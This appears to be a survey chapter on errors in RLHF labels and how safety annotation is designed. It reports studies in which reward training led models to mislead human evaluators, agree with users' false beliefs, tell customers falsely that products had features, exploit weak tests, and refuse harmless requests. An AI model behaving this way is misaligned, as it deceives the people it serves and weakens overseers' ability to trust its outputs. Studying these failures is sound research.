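Random errors move the measured preference closer to an even split, but they can't reverse it unless the error rate e exceeds 50%. More data makes up for these errors. If 60% of careful annotators prefer A, an error rate of 23% lowers A's share of the labels to about 55%, and a developer needs roughly 3.5 times as many labels to be equally sure that A is ahead.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by training reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with some of the labels flipped. The average reward gap halved at 16% flipped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The formula predicts halving at about 15% for a pair with a 95% preference and 25% for a very close pair, so the smaller model's result is consistent with it, while the larger model tolerated more flipped labels than it predicts.

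Besides shrinking the gap, random errors made the smaller model rely more on response length, a surface cue, because the labels gave it less to learn from. With 30% of labels flipped, the correlation between the model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

A developer could easily miss these effects. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, even though it preferred a different response in 11% of them. Written reasons may not reveal wrong labels either. Wu asked 50 people to justify their choices, but sometimes secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. The participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many praised the response they had turned down.

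Wrong labels did much more damage when they were all on close pairs. Wu took the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps and flipped every label. The smaller model then disagreed with the original one on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were flipped at random. Flipping every close label reverses the training signal from those pairs, so the errors no longer cancel out. Two well-written responses that differ in a single fact would probably count as a close pair.

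### Systematic errors

Suppose response B contains a false claim but sounds more convincing than the accurate response, A, so 60% of annotators prefer B. The table compares the chance that most labels favour A in this case with the chance under the random errors above.

| Number of labels | Random errors (74% of labels favour A) | Systematic errors (40% of labels favour A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 40% |
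| 11 | 96% | 25% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

Collecting more labels makes the right answer nearly certain if the errors are random, but the wrong answer nearly certain if they are systematic. Developers rarely collect 101 labels for one pair, but a reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs. If labellers consistently prefer confident wording across those pairs, the effect is the same as repeating a systematic error on one pair.

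Real labels seem to contain errors that lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random inconsistency would have left the averages roughly unchanged. These were judgements of harm, though, and errors about facts may follow a different pattern.

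Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next in an idealised version of RLHF with unlimited data. Training changes the probability of each response as follows:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β controls how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. Raising β can compensate for random labelling errors, but it makes the effect of systematic errors worse. With accurate labels, the reward gap is 2.9, so training with a β of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by 19. Random errors reduce that multiplier to 2.9, but raising β to about 2.8 restores the full effect. With the systematic errors in the table, the gap is −0.4, so training with a β of 1 cuts the odds of the accurate response by a third, and raising β to 2.8 would cut them by two thirds.

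Shapira and colleagues apply this to users who state a false belief. Under light training, a model agrees with such users more often if agreeing responses earn higher rewards, on average, than responses that correct the user. Only pairs that set agreement against correction can create this difference. Strong preferences count for more than weak ones, so a slight majority for agreement does not guarantee that agreeing responses earn more. If annotators favour the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, correcting responses will earn slightly higher rewards on average.

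They then measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They added an incorrect hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger batch made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

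This shows that the rewards favour agreement with false beliefs on many prompts, but not that annotators' errors caused this, since the reward models may have picked up the tendency in other ways. Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. A developer has to know which beliefs are false to apply it, so some of the checking is still needed.

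### An experiment on convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to spot. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had supplied the reference label for each question, but the evaluators in the experiment had three minutes. At 180 words a minute, they could read about a seventh of the passage, though they could skim for the relevant part.

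The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers recruited from the freelancing site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests, and earned between $1 for a confident wrong judgement and $9 for a confident correct one. Wen and colleagues had dropped 20 other recruits after a training round, for reasons such as carelessness or blindly agreeing with the model.

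The reading task used two reward models for RLHF. One was trained on human judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare responses from two chatbots. For the programming task, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

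The table compares the models before and after RLHF. The last row covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs judged correct | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

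After training with the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted on the reading task rose by 24.1 percentage points, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The models had hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives figures from the experiment showing that accuracy fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. In the task-specific setting, evaluators judging the trained model did worse than chance.

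Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' output as the earlier models'. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model was better at inventing plausible evidence and sticking to one line of argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

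Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

The experiment used the three- and ten-minute judgements to evaluate the models after training, not to train them. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show what happens when annotators have less time to label training data.

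### Problems with the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna et al. had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question.

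The reward models scored each answer and its argument from only the question and the two options, without the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct. The model under training usually couldn't work out the correct answer either. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, whatever the question.

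They then ran a corrected version of the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not take in such long texts. They also had the model explain its reasoning before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

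In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model clearly needed the stories to learn. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This undercuts their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result, since changing the model or the prompts was enough to stop the decline.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The corrected model still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and nobody knows whether people would find those answers more convincing than the wrong answers it gave before training. They also did not rerun the programming experiment or the reading experiment that used the task-specific reward. Each corrected run took about three days on eight high-end processors, which limited how many runs they could do.

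The critics found that the training code cut off about a third of the programming problems. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people struggle to read. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

Wen and colleagues replied that the rewards were flawed by design, because they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They said that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also pointed out that they never told the models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded them for it.

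A reward model that isn't given the story is a reasonable stand-in for an annotator who checks nothing, but a poor one for an annotator who has three minutes and the passage on screen and can at least look for a quotation. The original paper presents its setup as a standard form of RLHF and doesn't mention that the stories were cut short or that the reward model wasn't given them, so readers could not have known how unusual the training was.

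Both sides accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings, which they distinguish from the labels of paid annotators. The two sides disagree about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, and the experiment can't settle that. Its 24-point figure is not a good estimate of the harm from hurried labels.

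### Later measurements

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of checking. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while the customer could see at most their prices. A language model played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 preference labels for training. In one version, it chose straight after the conversations. In another, it first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, such as whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

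When the simulated customer chose straight away, its satisfaction rose during training while the real value of its purchases fell. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. The average score ended up below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. When the customer learned about the outcome before choosing, satisfaction and real value both rose.

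Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, later measured what assistants trained on the immediate choices told customers. They looked at how often the assistant said that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted:

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
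| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the assistant treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates changed much less than its claims to customers, so confusion about the products does not fully explain the change in those claims.

These effects are large, but the setting was close to a worst case. The customer could not check any claim, and a false "yes" nearly always made a product sound better. A human annotator can look up some claims and may already know whether others are true. No human annotators supplied the preferences, so the experiment shows how unchecked approval can distort a model, but not how large the distortion is in a typical RLHF project.

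Systematic errors in a reward don't always do this much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied models that learn to program by passing automatic tests. Tests that are too weak cause systematic errors because they accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained a small model on 250 programming tasks with about three tests each, and an identical model on the same tasks with about 105 stricter tests each. On new tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher, and the statistical analysis indicated that a lead of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

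The weak tests rewarded bad code. About 48% of the programs that passed them but failed the stricter tests were wrong, while faults in the tests explained many of the other cases. But these programs did not become more common during training, so the model seems to have kept making mistakes it already made rather than learning to exploit the tests.

One possible reason is that each gap in the tests applied to a particular task, so no single trick worked everywhere. Confident wording can win approval on almost any subject, so a model gains much more from learning it. The models were also small, the training was short, and no people judged the programs. Zhang cites experiments on arithmetic in which systematic errors did more harm. Performance sometimes levelled off below what the model could have reached, and sometimes collapsed. The outcome depended on the pattern of the errors, and the overall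 error rate did not predict it.

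## Why judging safety takes a different kind of work

An annotator with enough time and good sources can find most of the false claims in a response, but that doesn't show whether the response is safe, because a harmful response may contain only true claims. How much harm it does can depend on who reads it, what the whole text enables them to do, and how the developer's policy defines harm.

### When the accurate answer is the more harmful one

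*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. An accurate, step-by-step answer is very helpful and extremely harmful. An annotator who only counted true claims would prefer it to a refusal. Findeis and colleagues' fact-checking tool made a similar mistake when it chose an accurate answer although the correct choice was a refusal.

Safety also depends on the user's purpose, which the prompt may not reveal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, while the other bluntly asks how to light the compound. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second, although answering either would have been equally dangerous in the wrong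 hands. An annotator can't find out by searching whether the user runs firework displays or wants to hurt someone.

OpenAI has since changed its policy on illicit behaviour, and the test is now whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The policy allows a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, for example, but not detailed instructions. Splitting instructions into claims can hide this kind of harm, because a list of materials, a temperature and an order of steps might each appear in a textbook but can together form usable instructions.

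Someone also has to interpret the policy. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that a rule to "minimize harm" could cover only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well. In one test, they asked GPT-4 to operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in the lift to protect them. It later let them out under the same wording of the law, because it judged that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

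### How BeaverTails moved from one stage to two

To build BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, Ji and colleagues had a small model, Alpaca-7B, respond to prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A contractor chose 70 full-time annotators from a pool of about 200. Each had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test.

For the first two weeks, annotators decided whether each question and answer was safe and then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, all in one stage. The researchers rejected every batch. They disagreed with the annotators about how far a response's correctness should count towards its harmlessness, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. Much of the ranking data was unusable, because a ranking is unreliable if the safety labels behind it are wrong.

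The researchers then divided the work into two stages:

1. Annotators check each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm. The pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. Annotators see several responses to the same prompt, with their safety labels, and rank them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Safe responses must come above unsafe ones in the harmlessness ranking.

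The categories are hate speech; discrimination; violence; financial crime and theft; privacy violations; drugs, weapons and banned substances; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexual content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse.

Under the compromise that settled the dispute over correctness, the guidelines count a false claim as harmful only if it concerns personal safety, the law or morality. An answer that confuses the events of 6 January 2021 with a Ukrainian election is therefore wrong but safe. An accurate statement can still be unsafe, for example if it presents statistics about a disadvantaged group without enough care.

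Annotators still need to know some facts to apply this rule. For example, the guidelines call it a dangerous scientific error for a response to say that eating 4,000 mg of salt is safe if the user controls other sources. But the World Health Organization recommends staying below 5,000 mg of salt a day, so the response is close to standard advice. The example may have been meant to say sodium.

Over two months, annotators' agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the new design and estimate its effect at about 15%. The annotators were also gaining experience, and the researchers were answering their questions almost daily, so the design's effect is hard to isolate.

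In the larger of the two released datasets, annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which of two responses was less harmful. The categories seem to have helped annotators more in deciding whether a response was acceptable than in comparing two responses.

The new procedure also took a lot of work. For a prompt with three responses, the first stage involves 42 category checks, and the second adds two rankings. The 333,963 annotations in the larger dataset required about 4.7 million category checks. Many of these take almost no time, since an annotator can immediately see that a question about tax evasion doesn't involve animal abuse. The second stage produced 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness, in total twice as many as a single overall preference would need. The contractor's quality team reviewed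 every annotation, and the researchers checked at least 10% again. The researchers also corrected any comparisons affected by safety labels that annotators had flagged as wrong.

Ji and colleagues tested whether separate rankings improved the trained model. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original Alpaca-7B 82.6% of the time on harmlessness and 85.6% on helpfulness. For a model trained on a single combined ranking, the figures were 68.6% and 65.1%. The two trained models also used different training methods, so the separate rankings may not explain the whole gap.

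### Splitting a policy into yes-or-no statements

The first stage of BeaverTails resembles claim decomposition, except that the annotator splits up the policy instead of the response. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had already tried this at DeepMind. They wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", and asked raters whether a conversation broke them.

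Specific rules made raters more consistent. Their chance-adjusted agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules, and 0.37 on whether it broke one general rule against harmful statements. But when people tried to make the chatbot break the general rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered.

To avoid fatigue, each rater judged no more than five rules per conversation. Checking all 23 rules with two raters on each would therefore take at least ten raters. Glaese and colleagues did this kind of full check only for a comparison, and normally asked about one rule per conversation.

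Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gave most of this work to an AI grader at OpenAI. They split a policy into "propositions", which are yes-or-no statements about a response. One proposition is that the response contains a short apology, and another is that it uses judgemental language. Rules then combine the propositions, as in this simplified example:

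| Type of request | Ideal response | Less good | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model should refuse | Refuses without judging the user | Refuses but judges the user | Complies |
| The model should comply | Complies and is helpful | Complies but is unhelpful | Does not comply |

A refusal is ideal for a request the model should decline and unacceptable for one it should answer, so someone has to classify the request first. This step also causes disagreement. Human labels agreed with the automated system on 85% of the requests it said the model should answer.

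During training, the rules add to the score from an ordinary reward model:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R is the reward model's score for helpfulness. Each φ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that a proposition is true, and each w is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write good and deliberately flawed responses, then adjusted the weights until the good ones scored higher.

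The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand and used them to refine the grader's instructions. The grader had to be a large model. The largest they tested, similar in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for the next largest and 43.8% for the smallest.

For comparison, annotators with several months' experience of similar policies rated four responses to each prompt in a set of about 6,700. The first model trained on their ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The instructions had not said how often annotators should include a needless refusal among the four responses, so the reward model saw too few examples of refusals with low ratings. The researchers added more and trained the model again. Members of the team then judged the final models without knowing which was which:

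| Training data | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human safety ratings was the safest, but it refused harmless requests far more often. Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based model because their overall score weights safety and avoiding needless refusals equally. A developer who considers a dangerous answer much worse than a needless refusal might choose differently.

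Rules are easier to correct than labels. In one experiment, some annotators judging responses to people considering self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem in a preference dataset often means relabelling the data, whereas with rules, developers can edit the rule and run the grader again once they notice the problem.

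### From yes or no to degrees of harm

Later projects have extended the use of separate criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) puts safety checks among its "essential" criteria, which a response must meet to be valid. In *QUBRIC* (2026), an AI judge applies the same yes-or-no safety criteria to every question, along with criteria specific to that question. *RUBAS* (2026) applies the method to AI agents, which can do harm through their actions as well as their words. It has separate criteria for the tools an agent uses, the inputs it gives them and its final response.

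OpenAI has moved towards grading the severity of harm. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues scored helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplied them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A dangerous answer with a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0.1 earns 0.1 overall. A refusal that suggests useful alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning 0.6 overall. In a controlled experiment, this method produced safer responses than training on refusals when a request could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

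People often disagree about severity. In *FIGS* (2026), trained raters scored sycophancy on a four-point scale. They gave the same score only 53–55% of the time, but their scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time. When raters agreed on the score, they mostly agreed on which rules the model had broken.

Evaluators also have to compare responses across related prompts, because judging them one at a time can miss inconsistent behaviour. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gives models three versions of the same task, with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. Some models look safe on average but handle the three versions inconsistently, or behave differently after a small change in wording.

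Clearer rules can reduce disagreement between AI judges too. He et al. tested 5,000 scenarios based on real chatbot conversations and found that verdicts became more consistent when ambiguous rules were rewritten or came with instructions for interpreting them. The verdicts weren't necessarily more correct, since judges can apply a bad rule consistently.

### How stable harm labels are

The same person sometimes judges nearly identical requests very differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues analysed a dataset in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). One person gave 100 to a request for help raising a nuclear reactor's power while bypassing its safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. A question about finding weaknesses in software received 93 and 12 from the same person.

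For three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. This is useful evidence that ratings are unstable, but it comes from only three pairs, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent.

The study's appendix suggests that removing inconsistent annotators changes fewer majority verdicts than the headline figure of 18.6%. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each of the 150 prompts and took the majority verdict. When they removed the less consistent half of the annotators, 17 verdicts (11%) differed from the full group's. When they removed the more consistent half instead, 11 differed. The published figure seems to add these two results, which total 28 verdicts, or 18.7%.

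The reported shift of 13 points on the rating scale also looks too large. It is the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half that.

The study's measure of inconsistency is another problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. But the dataset deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts. Someone who rates every mention of self-harm as dangerous will look consistent, while someone who distinguishes a request for support from a request for methods will look inconsistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings.

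### Carelessness and differences in values

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that carelessness explains most of the instability, because they also found it among annotators who passed attention checks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that labels may also change with the rater's state at the time. Outsiders can seldom test this, because many datasets don't reliably identify who gave each label.

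Showing annotators some items twice can help developers understand unusual verdicts. If an annotator's two verdicts conflict, the annotator may have been careless or may have no settled view. If the annotator gives the same unusual verdict both times, a difference in values is more likely, although they may understand "harmful" differently from everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

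They analysed a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) that was designed to study disagreement. People disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm. People tended to rate prompts involving child abuse, self-harm or crime higher than those involving psychological or social harm.

Raters tended to see more harm if they had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often, and less if they were male, liberal or more educated. These and other personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from the instability that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

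Even small differences can bias a dataset if its annotators have similar backgrounds. Ji and colleagues acknowledged this problem with their own team and planned to recruit more widely. A more diverse group may agree less, but, as Coyne argues, agreement is the wrong test when labels should represent a population's views.

Annotators don't always agree more as they gain experience, either. For *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of responses to sensitive questions, agreement on which responses were acceptable fell from 0.51 to 0.28 over successive rounds of annotation. Later rounds may have included more borderline cases.

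### When a judgement needs a specialist

Anyone can see that a response contains numbered steps, but it may take a chemist to tell whether following them would produce a dangerous substance. Judging whether the response makes harm easier also requires knowing what is already widely available and which steps people usually get stuck on. The same problem arises with code that may break into a system and with medical advice that is safe for most patients but dangerous for a few.

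The BeaverTails guidelines avoid part of this problem by having annotators ignore correctness when they rank responses by helpfulness. A confident but useless drug recipe can therefore rank above an accurate but less detailed one. This lets people without chemistry training rank the responses, but the labels don't show which response would help someone make the drug.

Specialists can also help write the rules. Glaese and colleagues consulted a legal expert about their rules on legal, financial and medical advice, so that raters could apply short rules without legal training. This works best when the rule is simple, such as a ban on financial advice. To apply a rule that allows general information about viruses but forbids details that would help someone make a weapon, a rater must still be able to recognise those details.

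Even specialists make mistakes, and they can't safely test a weapon recipe to find out whether it works.

### The strain of reading harmful text

Safety annotators also have to read a lot of disturbing material. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, annotators marked 55% of the responses as unsafe. If 70 people shared the work equally, each labelled about 2,600 responses as unsafe.

The design of a safety task can make the material workers read more harmful. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a model and choose the more harmful of two responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from that response. They collected about 44,000 comparisons this way. They warned workers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. They concluded that choosing the worse response was probably a poor way to teach a model good behaviour, and advised others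 to have workers choose the better one.

Glaese and colleagues let raters skip any task or rule without losing pay, surveyed their well-being and limited how much data they collected on sensitive topics. These measures protect raters, but a developer who adopts them needs more annotators or has to accept fewer labels on the worst material.

Specific rules can reduce how much harmful text people need to read. Glaese and colleagues trained two kinds of model to detect rule violations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that judged each rule separately scored 0.81 after training on half of the data, while a general safety model scored 0.77 after training on all of it.

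## Ways to reduce the labour, and what each gives up

A developer who lacks the labour to verify every comparison can collect many quick, less accurate labels or a few verified ones. Most methods in between save work by leaving some claims, or some kinds of response, unchecked.

### Many quick labels or a few verified ones

In 1,000 hours of paid annotation, a developer could collect about 30,000 quick comparisons at about two minutes each. The same hours would cover only about 880 verified comparisons at the speed of JSFactCheckBench, which is about 68 minutes each.

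The developer can spread the quick labels over 30,000 pairs, or collect several for each pair and go with the majority. If each annotator is right with probability p and they err independently, a majority of three is right with probability

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With p at 77%, the accuracy annotators reached on pairs with planted errors, P is 87%.

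| Labels per pair | Pairs labelled in 1,000 hours | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if everyone makes the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 87% | 77% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 92% | 77% |
| 7 | 4,300 | 95% | 77% |

Real annotators fall between the last two columns. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people recruited online judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, using web searches if they wished. Single ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of about 5.5 ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%, whereas five independent raters of the same quality would have reached 90%. Voting therefore produced little more than a third of the gain that the formula predicts. Ties were counted as "inaccurate", which may explain part of the shortfall, but most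 of the raters must have been wrong on many sentences.

In a later round, single ratings from the same pool of people were right 82.7% of the time, which beats the earlier majority vote. Jain and colleagues credit practice. The later raters also took longer, about 4.6 minutes per sentence instead of 2.4, so the extra time may have helped too. (The 4.6 minutes is an average over four experiments, some of which gave raters help from an AI.)

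If errors are random, collecting more quick labels takes less time than verifying comparisons. At an error rate of 23%, a developer needs about 3.5 times as many labels on a close pair to make up for the errors, but can collect 34 quick labels in the time one verified comparison takes. Verification that takes this long makes sense only for errors that annotators share, or where someone needs a record of the evidence. A developer can find out how serious the shared errors are by verifying a small sample. Verifying 100 pairs would take about 113 hours and measure the error rate of the quick labels to within about eight percentage points. It would also show whether the wrong labels tend to favour, say, the longer response.

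### Claims and evidence prepared by machine

A machine can split the responses, search for evidence and suggest verdicts, so that the annotator only has to correct its work. Some of the clearest measurements of the time saved come from a different task, marking the grammatical structure of Czech sentences. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four annotators marked some texts from scratch and corrected a program's output on others. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long, so correcting saved about 40% of the time.

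Accuracy hardly changed. Without other aids, annotators gave 94.5% of words the right grammatical link and label when they worked from scratch, and 95.0% when they corrected the program's output. They also agreed with each other more when correcting, probably because the program's output influenced them all, so higher agreement is poor evidence that corrected work is more accurate.

Grammar suits this method unusually well. The program was right about nine times out of ten in earlier tests, and the annotator can see the whole sentence. Facts are harder, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found when they asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but had in fact prepared them by hand and planted errors of several kinds:

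| Error in the suggested figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or type of emission | 77% |
| Figure breaks a rule about what to count | 31% |

The rules were on the screen, but participants had to understand them to see the mistake. Similarly, an annotator reviewing a machine-generated list of claims can easily spot a wrong date by looking back at the response, but has to think harder to notice that a claim has lost its context or that a passage supports only half of it.

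Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Asking annotators for evidence only when they reject a claim creates the same temptation to accept. Asking for a passage whether they accept or reject removes the temptation but takes more time. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did.

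Developers can also choose how much of an AI's work to show raters. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and tested nine ways of presenting its output, using 280 sentences it was unsure about. Showing search results with quotations from web pages raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than with no help, and there was no overall benefit.

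Even the quotations stopped helping once raters had more practice, and showing practised raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The specialists studied by Huang and colleagues did benefit from an AI's verdicts, but Jain's raters were not specialists and saw only sentences that were difficult for the AI. For ordinary annotators, it seems safer to show an AI's evidence than its judgement.

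A developer can go further and let machines do all the labelling. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) estimated in *MUCH* that people would need about 100 hours to label its roughly 34,000 claims, at 350 an hour. Two OpenAI models each labelled all of them for a total of about $50. A set of rules split the answers into claims by cutting at punctuation and common words such as "the", which took 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers. These fragments often make no sense alone, so whoever judges them needs the whole answer.

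To remove doubtful labels, Dentan and colleagues kept only answers where both models agreed on every claim. On a sample of these, the models' labels matched those of two people almost as well as the two people matched each other. But the filter removed 39% of the claims, mostly from longer answers. By the published totals, the discarded answers averaged 8.5 claims and the rest 4.3. Longer answers give the models more claims to disagree about, so a filter like this tends to remove the responses that are hardest to check. The questions were also easy to research, since a single known Wikipedia page contained the answer to each.

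### An AI annotator that can search

Findeis and colleagues built an AI annotator that compares whole responses. It works in three steps:

1. A language model answers questions about each response, such as whether running code would help to judge it, and uses the answers to choose tools. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI annotator makes the choice. If a tool seems useful for only one of the two responses, the system picks at random between using tools and leaving the choice to the ordinary annotator.
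2. The chosen tools examine each response. The fact-checking tool splits it into self-contained claims and runs up to three web searches for each. Other tools run programs or check calculations.
3. A language model reads the prompt, both responses and all the results, then picks a winner and explains why.

The researchers added these steps to several ordinary annotators. One used a simple prompt that asked which response was better, and another used a stronger prompt that had the model write its own answer before comparing. The table shows how often annotators based on GPT-4o picked the correct response, compared with 50% for guessing.

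| Material | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Strong | 78% | 80% |
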